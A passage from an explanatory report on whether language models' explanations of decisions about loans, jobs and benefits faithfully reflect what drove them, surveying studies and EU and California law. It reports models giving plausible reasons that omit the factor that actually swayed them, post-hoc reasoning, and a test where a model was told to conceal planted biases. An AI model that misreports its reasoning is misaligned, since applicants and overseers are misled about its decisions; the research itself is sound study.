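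The researchers then asked each model why it had left the item out. After the mild justification, the three models gave the real reason in 14%, 35% and 71% of cases. After the absurd one, they did so in 1%, 5% and 18%. Otherwise they gave respectable reasons unrelated to the inserted sentence, such as covering a range of fields. The researchers seem to have asked the question even when the item had stayed on the list, which would make these rates somewhat too low. They also wrote the inserted sentence themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often models misreport reasoning they produced unaided. Still, it gives the bank a good reason to store what the model wrote before it decided, and not to rely on asking it later when Leila complains.

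Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can also be a justification for a conclusion it has already reached. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that a simple statistical tool could predict a model's final answer from its internal activity before the model had written any reasoning. Shifting that activity in the right direction changed the answer, so the tool had found something that influenced the outcome. This happened on some reasoning tasks and may not happen on all of them, but nobody could tell from the text whether the model had settled on its answer before reasoning.

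According to Luo and colleagues, Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that social stereotypes sometimes influenced models' answers without appearing in their written reasoning. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, planted hints about the answer in questions they gave to newer models trained to reason at length. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the models used the hints but mentioned them in their reasoning less than half the time. Both studies relied on cues meant to sway the models, and a model that ignored the cues would pass. Later researchers therefore looked for tests closer to ordinary decisions.

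### Finding the factors a model leaves out

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) presents an automatic search for unverbalized biases, which are factors that systematically shift a model's decisions but don't appear in the model's stated reasoning. The search needs no access to the model's internal workings and has four main steps.

1. Propose a factor. The program sorts the applications into ten groups of similar ones and picks three from each. A language model reads these 30 applications and suggests what might sway a decision. It doesn't see how the model under test decided them.
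2. Vary it. For each factor, a language model writes two versions of an application, one that emphasises the factor and one that removes or reverses it. A further check throws out factors whose two versions differ in other ways as well.
3. Test for flipped decisions. The model under test decides both versions, and the program counts the applications that succeed in only one of them.
4. Check the reasoning. Where the decision flipped, another language model reads the reasoning and records whether it cites the factor as a reason. The program drops the factor if the reasoning cites it in more than 30% of these cases.

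The third step checks whether the flips go mostly one way. Suppose the factor is a sentence about religion. If 60 applicants get a loan only with the sentence and 58 get one only without it, the flips are probably noise. If the numbers are 90 and 30, the sentence almost certainly matters. The program requires stronger evidence when it tests many factors at once, because some would otherwise seem to matter by chance.

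The researchers ran the search on three tasks, in which models decided whether to interview applicants for a software job (1,336 cases), approve loans (2,500 cases) or admit students to university (1,500 cases). They tested seven models, all from 2025, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.

In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when the application gave them a minority religion than when it gave them a majority one. Over 2,500 applications, that is a difference of about 93 loans. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed between the two versions. In one pair, both applications had the same debts and income. The model treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in the version it refused and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the version it approved, and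 either explanation would have seemed reasonable to the person who received it.

That pair also shows why a reader can't detect the problem from the refused application alone. The debts in it were real, and a careful loan officer might well have worried about them. But the debts were the same in both versions, so they can't explain why only one was refused, and a reader can learn that only by comparing the two.

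The choice of a 30% threshold affects which factors count as unverbalized. Religion counted for Claude, although Claude cited it in about one flipped case in eight. A factor cited in 40% of flipped cases would not count, although the applicants in the other 60% would get reasons that omit it. The researchers found that the exact threshold made little difference, because models tended to cite a factor either often or hardly ever.

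The effects were small, between 1.5 and 6 percentage points. The researchers regard them as lower bounds because their strict statistics miss weaker biases. They also point out that a shift of 3 to 5 points would alter tens of thousands of decisions if companies used these models widely. All the hidden gender biases they found favoured women, and all the hidden racial and ethnic ones favoured minorities, as in several of the hiring experiments described earlier. The researchers also found factors that a conventional audit of race and gender would miss. Both versions of Gemma 3 were more likely to approve loan applications written in a formal tone, and QwQ-32B favoured job candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job advert didn't mention languages.

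To test the search, the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour or penalise certain applicants and not to reveal this in its reasoning. The search caught 85% of these planted biases. When they told the model to state its bias openly, the search correctly left the factor out every time. However, the rewritten applications could contain unintended clues, and some combined details in unlikely ways, such as a Hispanic name with a Hindu affiliation. The search also counts a factor as cited even if the model mentions it only to dismiss it. Grok 4.1 Fast often noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant to the loan, so its good results may partly reflect this rule. A hidden factor isn't always improper, so a person has to decide whether, for example, a preference for formal writing is unfair.

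Hidden influences can be much larger when a model compares pieces of writing. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six models choose the better of two texts and give a brief reason. They added false labels, such as a date of 1950 for one text and 2025 for the other, then swapped the labels. With pairs of creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku chose the first text 71 percentage points more often when that text had the newer date, and never mentioned dates in its reasons. GPT-4o's choices shifted by 16 points, and it never mentioned dates either. Two models cited the date in about half of their reasons when the texts were answers to factual questions, but rarely or never did so for creative writing. These are older models, and the researchers used only 100 pairs for each comparison. The result is still worrying for essay marking, where a student would want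 to know if something other than her writing had affected her mark.

### Predicting the next decision

Arcuschin and colleagues searched for failures and found them, but their results don't show how good explanations usually are. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured this by testing whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. For example, if the bank's model really refused Leila because of her missed payments, a reader of its letter should expect it to approve a similar applicant who has missed none.

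The researchers gave a model a case, such as a description of an employee, and asked it for an answer and an explanation. Then they chose a similar case from the same real dataset, differing in at most two facts. A second model, the predictor, saw the first case and its answer, and had to guess how the first model would answer the new case. It guessed once without the explanation and once with it. The measure, called normalized simulatability gain, compares the two results:

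gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose the predictor is right in 70% of cases without the explanation and 79% with it. The gain is (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, which means the explanation removed 30% of the predictor's errors. A gain of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean the explanation made predictions less accurate. Dividing by the possible improvement matters because a predictor that is already right 95% of the time can improve by only five percentage points.

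The team tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases. The questions included whether a patient had heart disease, whether an employee would soon leave and whom a self-driving car should hit in an unavoidable accident. Every model's explanations helped predictors, with gains of 11% to 37%. The results were similar when predictors read the model's written reasoning instead of an explanation addressed to the user. Larger models gave better explanations in the Qwen 3 family, but size made no clear difference among the commercial models.

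One weakness of this method is that language models stand in for human readers. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, examined a related test in which a model must predict another model's classifications. They found that the predicting models seemed to solve the task themselves and changed few of their answers when given explanations. In some versions of the test, the highest-scoring "explanation" gave away what the hidden labels meant. Mayne and colleagues' measure partly protects against the first problem, because a predictor that ignored the explanation would do equally well without it and show no gain. But their results don't measure how much a loan officer or an applicant would learn from the same text.

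The gain also varied widely around the average. It was 42.8% for questions about diabetes but only 6.0% for the self-driving car dilemmas. For some combinations of model and subject, explanations didn't help at all or made predictions worse. The researchers classed between 5% and 15% of explanations as highly misleading, meaning that they led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The weakest models produced the most of these, while the rate for the leading models was around 7%.

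In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the men and women changed places, it swerved, so the men died both times. A reader of its explanation would have expected it to drive on again. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation in the same dilemma.

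The example looks like one of Arcuschin and colleagues' hidden biases, but it may not be typical. Mayne and colleagues found that misleading explanations of income predictions were associated with education and occupation, but not with sex, race or age. They conclude that explanations mislead mainly because models describe poorly how they use the facts relevant to the task, rather than because they conceal prejudice. Some failures also occur because models answer the same question differently on different occasions, and no explanation can make a random answer predictable. This accounted for less than half of the shortfall in the two models they checked.

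### What a model knows about itself

An explanation could help a reader predict a model's decisions even if it wasn't based on any information about the model's own workings. A sensible guess about why a bank would refuse Leila is often right, whoever makes it. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. This second model had access to the case and the answer but had no part in the original decision.

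| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from other models' explanations | Advantage in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Some advantages differ slightly from the subtraction because of rounding. In every family, models explained their own decisions better than outsiders did, even when the outsiders were stronger models. For most of the models, part of the advantage could come from seeing their own written reasoning. The Gemma 3 models don't produce such reasoning but still had an advantage, which suggests they have some knowledge of how they make decisions.

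In the table, other models' explanations provided roughly nine-tenths of the gain, although those models had only guessed at the reasons. Self-explanations may therefore help with prediction mostly because they reflect good general knowledge of how such decisions usually go. That knowledge helps least when a decision depends on something unusual or improper, which is when Leila would most need to know the reason.

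Other studies of self-knowledge have also had mixed results. In one experiment described in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a model trained to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations did better than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. But when researchers asked models whether sentences were grammatical, a model's stated judgements matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly reports that models guessed their own temperature setting no better than another model's.

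*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers trained models to make choices using random weights for features of the options, then asked the models in a separate conversation how much weight they gave each feature. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't guess them from common sense. Untrained models' reports were almost unrelated to the weights, while the trained models' reports were accurate. Yet the training might have taught a model a fact about itself, as a person might know that she is colour-blind without observing how her eyes work. In that case, the model could describe its usual preferences correctly and still be wrong about why it made a particular choice.

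*Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that models can have this kind of self-knowledge for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but that it is neither universal nor reliable. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) adds that accurate reports alone often can't establish it, so researchers also need evidence that the same internal process produces both the decision and the report. That evidence has to come from laboratory work, and a bank is more likely to have access only to what the model writes.

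An external explanation can be based on tests, because an analyst can change the facts of a case and run the decision model again. The outside models in the table only read the case. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) compared self-explanations with methods that examine the model's behaviour from outside, for the task of deciding whether two records refer to the same thing. Catherine Taylor lost her housing assistance because of a mistake in this kind of task. The self-explanations were fluent but not very faithful. The outside methods were substantially more reliable but needed much more computing power. So a bank shouldn't infer from Mayne and colleagues' comparison that the model is the best available source of explanations for its own decisions. Asking the model which change would have altered the outcome doesn't replace rerunning it with changed facts,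 because models are unreliable at answering that question too.

### A good average and a wrong letter

The two main studies seem to disagree because they measured different things. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) treats these as separate properties. The first is whether the reasoning helps an observer predict what the model will do on related cases, and the second is whether it lets a monitor catch an unwanted influence on an answer. A model can do well on the first and badly on the second.

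Suppose the bank's model decides 10,000 applications, mostly on missed payments, debts and income, and its explanations cite those factors. Religion changes the outcome for 400 applicants. A reader of the explanations can predict most decisions correctly, and ignoring religion lowers her accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. The explanations could therefore score well on Mayne and colleagues' measure. But if the model cites religion in only 12.4% of those 400 cases, about 350 people get a letter that omits the fact that decided their application.

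The measure can also hide individual failures because it is a net figure. In the example where accuracy rose from 70% to 79%, the explanations might have corrected nine wrong predictions in every hundred and done no harm, or they might have corrected 15 and turned six correct ones wrong. The gain is 0.30 in both cases.

Which of these matters depends on who is using the explanation. A manager who wants to know roughly how the model treats applicants can learn a good deal from reading a few hundred letters. Leila has only one. If loans were like the cases in the tests, around 7% of the leading models' letters would seriously mislead applicants about how the model treats people like them, and Leila couldn't tell from the text whether hers was among them. Mayne and colleagues say that their measure describes the average case and may not give enough assurance where safety requires a guarantee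 about the worst case.

Like Leila, a court or ombudsman reviewing her refusal has to decide about a single case. It could reasonably treat the model's explanation as a lead to investigate. If the letter gives missed payments as the reason, the bank can delete them from a copy of the application and see whether the model now approves it. If it does, the missed payments made a difference, but a factor the letter doesn't mention might also have been enough to change the result. The bank would have to test other factors separately, and it can test only the ones somebody thinks of.

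### Making explanations more faithful

Telling a model to explain its decisions faithfully is the easiest remedy, but it helps little. Luo and colleagues instructed three models to cite exactly the factors that influenced their answers to questions designed to reveal social bias. They measured the correlation between how much a factor affected the answers and how often the models cited it in their explanations, where 1 would be perfect. The instruction raised this correlation by 0.04 or less. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, also found that prompting worked less well than training, even when they described the faithfulness test to the model or let it reason for longer.

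One training method rewards a model for reasoning that lets a second model predict its answers. For example, the researchers added "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X" to a question. They rewarded reasoning that acknowledged the remark's influence when it had changed the model's answer, and reasoning that didn't claim any influence when it hadn't. They also had the model rewrite its unfaithful reasoning and trained it on the corrected versions. After training, a monitor reading the reasoning was 35 points better at telling whether such a remark had influenced the answer.

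On ordinary variations of a question, such as asking about "least" instead of "most", the improvement was only 2 points. Training on remarks suggesting that an answer was right also failed to carry over to remarks suggesting that one was wrong. This is a serious limitation for decisions about people, because nobody can list in advance every hint and detail that might sway a model. The method also doesn't stop the model from deferring to the professor. A bank's model could learn to admit that it took religion into account and go on doing so, although the bank would at least know what to correct.

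*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a model knowing what influenced its answer and disclosing it. The researchers inserted a word into a question and noted whether the answer changed. In one example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report. If the word "secretly" is added before "stays late", a model might stop describing this as helpful and decide that Jordan wants to take the credit. A faithful explanation should mention "secretly" if the word changed the answer and leave it out if it didn't.

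The researchers scored each model on the correlation between whether a word influenced its decision and whether it mentioned the word. A model would score 0.6 if it mentioned the word in 80% of the cases where it mattered and 20% of those where it didn't, assuming equal numbers of each. Before training, scores were near zero. The researchers first trained two small models to answer yes or no when asked whether the word had changed their decision. The models became fairly good at this, scoring between 0.54 and 0.66, but when they had to explain their decisions, they still often wrote that the word had no effect.

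Rewarding disclosure directly worked better, with scores of up to 0.66 on the kinds of change the models had trained on. Training on inserted words helped little or not at all with another kind of influence, such as a remark that a teacher favoured one answer. The models also wrote shorter explanations, which avoids false claims but gives readers less information. The researchers identified the influential words before training began, so part of the gain may come from changes in the models' decisions rather than from better disclosure.

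Luo and colleagues tried the reverse, making the decision fit the explanation. They ask the model for an answer and an explanation, delete from the case every fact that the explanation doesn't give as a reason, and submit the shortened case to the model in a new conversation. If the bank's model attributed its refusal of Leila to her missed payments and income, the program would delete her religion, her address history and everything else, then ask for a new decision. If the deletion is complete, the deleted facts can't influence that decision.

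With planted hints, the correlation between a fact's influence on the decision and its mention in the explanation rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for one model and from 0.34 to 0.92 for another. On the questions about social bias, the improvements were mostly modest and within the margin of error. The number of hidden influences fell from 12 to 6 for the largest model. It didn't fall for one of the smaller models, because that model cited different facts each time, so new hidden influences replaced the old ones.

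The method works with any model a bank can buy, and it prevents an improper influence instead of only reporting it. But if the model had relied on Leila's missed payments without mentioning them, the program would delete those too, and the bank might lend her money that she couldn't repay. Deleting a line about religion also may not remove the information, because models can infer such things from other details. The Singapore study found that they could infer ethnicity from the hobbies and activities on CVs. The method also does nothing about explanations that cite a factor that had no effect.

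The companies that sell the models do not guarantee that the models' explanations are faithful. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Mayne and colleagues quote, that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". A bank that wants to send out such explanations would have to test them itself, on its own applications and with the model version it uses.

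## Can the person affected use a model's explanation?

An explanation can be true but too incomplete to help the person who acts on it. In the United States, federal rules bar a family from public housing if it has net assets over $100,000 or owns a home it could live in. Suppose both rules exclude a family, but the explanation it receives mentions only its assets. If the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, the housing authority will refuse it again because of the home.

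Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, built this case from the real regulations and an invented family. A program that applies the rules made the decision. A language model, Gemma-4-12B, then generated the explanation from the rules, the application and the result. The model had no part in the decision, so its explanation is external and doesn't depend on whether the model can describe its own workings. The explanation cited the right regulation and a fact that did bar the family.

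### Why one true reason isn't enough

A reason here is a set of facts that is enough for a refusal, but would not be enough if any of them were left out. The family's assets are one reason and its home is another. A reason can also combine facts. Under the food assistance rules, someone who studies at least half-time is ineligible unless she meets an exemption. Studying at least half-time and not meeting an exemption together form one reason, and changing either fact removes it.

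Useful advice has to address every reason for a refusal. If an explanation leaves out all the facts in one reason, those facts stay the same and are enough for a refusal, whatever else the applicant changes. If it covers at least one fact from every reason, the remaining facts no longer contain a complete reason, and some change to the covered facts would get the application approved. A single fact can address every reason only if all the reasons share it, as in one system for controlling access to software projects, where every reason involved the user's role.

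Arunkumar calls this property recourse validity. Recourse is a change the person could make that would alter the decision. Changing the request itself doesn't count, so a student who wants a grant has no recourse if they could succeed only by applying for a different kind of aid.

Leila's bank could test its model by deleting her missed payments from a copy of the application and checking whether the decision changes. By the same logic, this test can fail when two reasons are each enough for a refusal. Deleting only one leaves the refusal in place, so neither seems to matter. The bank would have to delete both at once.

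Under the bank's original points table, a clean payment record would have made up for Leila's short time at her address. Eligibility rules often allow no such trade-off. In Arunkumar's simplified version of the housing rules, 2,204 of the 2,292 combinations of facts that lead to a refusal contain at least two reasons for it, so resolving only one would not change the decision. The share among actual applicants could be much lower, because the count covers every possible combination rather than real families.

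### Correct explanations that leave people refused

Arunkumar tested 20 language models on seven rule systems. Four control access to computing resources, and the other three set eligibility for food assistance, public housing and student aid in the United States. The models wrote 141,750 explanations. Another model listed the facts that each explanation cited, and a program worked out whether changing those facts could reverse the decision. Arunkumar also labelled 200 explanations by hand, and 95% of those labels matched the automated verdicts.

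The obvious check on an explanation is whether it gives a reason that the rules really produced. Arunkumar used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well this check identifies useful explanations. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen useful explanation scores higher on the check than a randomly chosen useless one, with ties counting as half. A perfect check has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has 0.5.

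For the small open models, the check scored 0.93 when the refusal had one reason and 0.49 when it had several. When there were several reasons, a correct explanation was no more likely to help than an incorrect one. Applicants would still have been refused after acting on 37% of the 17,859 explanations that gave at least one reason correctly and in full.

Another language model could identify the useful explanations only when asked the right question. When Arunkumar asked three models whether the reasons were true, they rated 84% to 89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5, and their ratings barely distinguished the useful ones. When asked whether changing exactly the cited facts would get the request approved, GPT-6 Luna identified the useful explanations with an AUROC of 0.97. A weaker model, Qwen3.8-27B, reached only 0.67 on the same question, so an organisation would also have to test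 the model it uses as a checker.

The most capable commercial models explained refusals much better than the small open models. On refusals that the researcher picked because they had several reasons, the top commercial models' explanations offered recourse in 92% to 99% of cases, compared with 23% to 70% for the small open models. But every group did worse as the number of reasons increased.

| Reasons for the refusal | Small open models | Small open models told to name every rule | Open models with reasoning switched on | Leading commercial models |
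|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

The last row is based on at most 34 cases, which needed changes to 4.5 facts on average. People with that many problems may be among those who most need housing or food assistance. About one time in six, even the leading models gave them an explanation that couldn't work.

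American lenders are advised that giving an applicant more than four reasons for a refusal is unlikely to help. This advice could cause the same trouble. If five rules each bar an applicant from a loan, a lender following the advice could list only four of the problems, and the applicant could correct all four and still be refused.

### Better instructions and better information

Asking a model to say what the person should change didn't help. On the three small models tested, this instruction changed the share of explanations that offered recourse by between −6 and +2 percentage points. Telling the model to name every rule that caused the refusal raised that share by 14 to 61 points among the open models that had room to improve. The explanations also became longer, and most of the small models cited more facts unrelated to the refusal.

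An organisation that owns the rules can do better still by computing all the reasons and giving them to the model to put into words. With this list, the three small models offered recourse in 95% of cases on average. When Gemma-4-31B, the best of the open models, had to explain refusals without seeing the rules, it offered recourse less often, falling from 97% to 58% of cases, and from 100% to 15% of the housing cases. An employer that asks a chatbot to explain a rejection by another company's software is in a similar position.

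All these percentages overstate how often explanations are useful, because an explanation counts as useful if any change to the cited facts would work, even one it doesn't suggest. Arunkumar also reran the rules with the changes that the explanations proposed. When 13 models addressed the applicant directly, their advice worked as written in only 8% to 56% of cases, depending on the model. A family might learn, for instance, that both its assets and its home are a problem, but get workable advice only about the assets.

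Sometimes facts an applicant can't change, such as her citizenship, are enough on their own for a refusal. This was true of 45% of the food assistance refusals with several reasons, 70% of those for student aid and 86% of those for housing. The right explanation would then tell her that nothing she can change would help, and save her the trouble of reapplying. Arunkumar didn't measure whether models tell applicants this.

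Nobody has repeated the experiment with real applicants. People might ask about other problems before they sell a house, or might assume that an official letter lists everything. According to Arunkumar, earlier user studies by Upadhyay and colleagues found that a list of reasons helped people as often as a counterfactual did, but each refusal in those studies had only one reason.

### Asking the model what would change its mind

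When a language model makes the decision itself, nobody can compute the reasons from a set of rules. Leila could instead ask the model for a counterfactual, a change to her application that would have got her the loan. Someone can test this kind of self-explanation by giving the model the changed application in a new conversation.

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested seven models this way. The models used two to four facts to predict whether someone earned over $50,000, whether a house cost over $1.5 million or whether a patient had heart disease. With so few facts, the researchers could ask a model about every possible combination, up to 1,936 per task, and find the smallest change that would flip each prediction.

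When the researchers asked only for a change that would flip the prediction, the models usually gave one that worked but was far larger than necessary. To turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest house available, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet, in 46% of cases. This is like telling Leila that she would get the loan if she had the highest income and no debts, which is true but which she could have guessed.

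When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models mostly proposed changes that were too small. In the income task, the share of proposed changes that flipped the prediction fell from 97% to 36%. In every task, each model found the smallest effective change in less than a third of cases. Leila might follow such advice, pay off part of her debts, and learn only when she reapplied that it wasn't enough.

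Arithmetic and randomness don't fully explain the failures. The reasoning models could compare the sizes of different changes almost perfectly. When the researchers reworded the income question 50 times for one model, 91.4% of the changes that had failed before failed every time. A better clue is that, in 30 samples of its written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 70B treated the decision as some other system's and never addressed what its own answer would be. But telling it to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

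These models date from 2025 or earlier, and larger models may do better on part of the problem. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten open models to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that the models' own classifications of them would change. The share of edits that worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. The edits usually stayed close to the original text, but the researchers couldn't tell whether smaller edits would also have worked, so the result doesn't show that larger models can find the smallest change. Asking a model to identify its key evidence first made its edits look more like human reasoning but less likely to change the classification.

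Leila's bank could check any counterfactual before sending it. It would rerun the application with the proposed change, discard the proposal if the model still refused the application, and try smaller changes until it found the point where the decision changes. The bank would have to leave the earlier decision out of the new run, because *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) found that models' answers shift considerably when the earlier decision is in the context. The advice would then rest on the bank's tests rather than on the model's ability to predict its own decisions.

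### Supplying the missing fact

Rejected candidates often hear that they lacked something. Suppose Dana's employer asks its model why it didn't choose her, and the model's output is that her CV mentions no payroll qualification. She could take a course, but she can't tell from this explanation whether the qualification would have changed the decision.

Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested such reasons with questions about films and people. In one case, a model had to pick the film whose director died later. It said it had ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because the film's profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence to the profile giving a date of death and asked again, and the model switched to that film. The date was another director's, but the test only required the profile to include one. When the added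 sentence was about Chilean football instead, the model kept its original choice.

The stated reason seldom had as clear an effect as this. The first experiment used three models, four options per question and about 380 usable cases. In 25 cases the missing fact moved the model to the rejected option and the irrelevant sentence didn't, while in seven the reverse happened. The difference is statistically significant but small, at 18 cases or about 5% of the total. With three other models the counts were 10 and 6, and with six options per question they were 32 and 15. Neither difference was significant after Rastogi allowed for the number of comparisons.

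The clearest effect came from a sentence that had nothing to do with the model's stated reason. In the experiment with six options, adding this sentence to an option's profile drew the model towards that option in 36 cases when the model had named it as rejected, and in 9 cases when the model hadn't mentioned it. Merely editing the rejected option's profile may therefore shift the choice. If Dana added a qualification to her CV and then got an interview, the employer couldn't conclude that the qualification was the reason unless it had also tried an irrelevant addition.

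The models were small (3 to 14 billion parameters), and a question about dead film directors is very different from a hiring decision. The sentences with the missing fact also read more naturally than the irrelevant ones, which may account for some of the effect. Rastogi concludes that it is still unknown whether the stated reasons caused the original choices. The test would be easy to repeat with job applications, though, and another finding suggests a quicker check. In about 32% of the rejections that named something specific, the profile already contained what the model said was missing, a mistake Dana could spot by rereading her CV.

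### Can an unfaithful explanation be useful?

*From Plausible to Actionable* argues that these explanations can be valuable even though their faithfulness is doubtful. The test it proposes is actionability, meaning whether an explanation helps people make better decisions and take effective action. It is an opinion paper with no experiment of its own, and it suggests three uses:

- A model can translate the results of more reliable but technical methods into ordinary language.
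- It can supply arguments for a human decision maker to weigh, such as the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis.
- Several models can offer different points of view, so that a group considers more than it otherwise would.

None of these uses depends on the model's ability to identify why it made a decision. Arunkumar's results support the first use, since even small models explained decisions well when given a complete list of reasons. The paper warns that a model may still distort the reasons when putting them into words, and recommends restricting its instructions, using a fixed output format and checking the result.

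These uses do little for Leila if all she has is the model's own account of why it refused her. According to the paper, an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon", and actionability adds to faithfulness rather than replacing it. How much this matters depends on what acting on the explanation would involve. If the letter gives missed payments as the reason, she can check her credit file in an hour, and will lose little if the letter is wrong. But a bank shouldn't let people make major changes, such as moving to a better-paid job, based on an explanation it hasn't tested.

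There is also some evidence that people learn from self-explanations. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that the explanations help people, not only other models, predict what a model will do, and that they make people more confident.

### Do explanations make people accept wrong decisions?

That confidence could be a problem if a fluent letter persuades Leila not to contest a mistake. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,000 human judgements of how plausible answers to common-sense questions were. People found an answer more plausible after reading a model's argument for it and less plausible after reading one against it, even though they needed little help from a model to judge such questions.

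*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports a study of people who couldn't easily check a model's answers themselves. School leavers saw eight difficult science and maths problems with a model's answers, half of which were wrong, and were paid for each answer they judged correctly. Some saw only the answers, some also saw an argument that each answer was right, and others also saw arguments on both sides. The figures below are calculated from the paper's accuracy rates.

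| What people saw | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 61% | 53% |
| An argument that it was right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

The researchers conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is correct, but their data support this only weakly. Acceptance of right answers rose by 14 points and acceptance of wrong ones by 5. With 25 people in each group, the 5-point rise could easily be chance. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was highest when people saw no explanation. Arguments on both sides gave the best balance, but that result comes from the same small groups.

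Other experiments have had mixed results on whether explanations help people catch errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations made people follow correct advice more often (74.6%, up from 69.9%) but made no clear difference to how often they overrode wrong advice. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations made people rely somewhat more on a model's predictions without making their decisions much more accurate. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explanations changed neither people's confidence nor how much they said they relied on the system.

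The best result for explanations comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. People corrected 47.5% of a model's wrong answers when they saw its explanations, compared with 27.5% when they saw only the answers. Their overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%. LSAT questions contain everything needed to answer them, so readers can probably notice when an explanation doesn't fit the question. Leila can similarly compare a letter with her own records, but she can't see how the bank's model weighed them.

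None of these experiments involved decisions about the participants themselves. Someone who has just been refused a loan has more reason to look for mistakes than someone earning 25 cents per correct judgement, and may be harder to persuade. She may also give up sooner if the letter sounds authoritative and contesting the decision takes effort. To find out, a bank could randomly send some refused applicants a letter with only the arguments for the refusal, and send others a letter that also includes the best argument against it. It could then compare how many in each group contest a refusal that later proves wrong.

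## Can human review supply the missing accountability?

Leila's bank might respond to doubts about its letters by having a loan officer make the final decision. She could then ask him why he refused her, complain to his manager and expect somebody to answer for a mistake. This only works if he actually decides. If he clicks "confirm" on every refusal the model proposes, the bank's files will name him as the decision-maker even though the model made the decisions.

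### When a score is already the decision

The EU's highest court, the CJEU, dealt with a similar problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and asked it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose which factors it had counted or how much weight each had, on the grounds that these were trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

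The court disagreed with SCHUFA and held that Article 22 of the GDPR applied, because the score itself met all of the article's conditions. The term "decision" was broad enough to include calculating a probability, and everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. The effect was significant because, according to the German court that had referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". So if a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is already a decision under Article 22.

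The judges worried about a gap in the law. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain its scoring to OQ, and the lender generally couldn't, because it wouldn't know how the score was calculated. The judges also took a side in the dispute about whether Article 22 is a prohibition or a right, calling it a "prohibition in principle" that applies even if nobody complains.

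The ruling leaves much open. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that it wasn't obvious that a SCHUFA score was a decision, and that the court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. The judges didn't say how often a low score must lead to a refusal. Refusal in almost every case is enough, but a lender that refuses 70% of low scorers might argue that it doesn't draw strongly on the score. The gap also arose because the case involved two companies. Dana's employer both ranks and rejects applicants, so it has all the information, and a court might look more closely at what its recruiter did.

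### California's three conditions

California defines human involvement by what the reviewer does. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) set special rules for businesses that use technology to replace, or "substantially replace", human judgement in significant decisions such as hiring and lending. Businesses must comply by 1 January 2027. A business isn't substantially replacing human judgement if a human reviewer meets three conditions:

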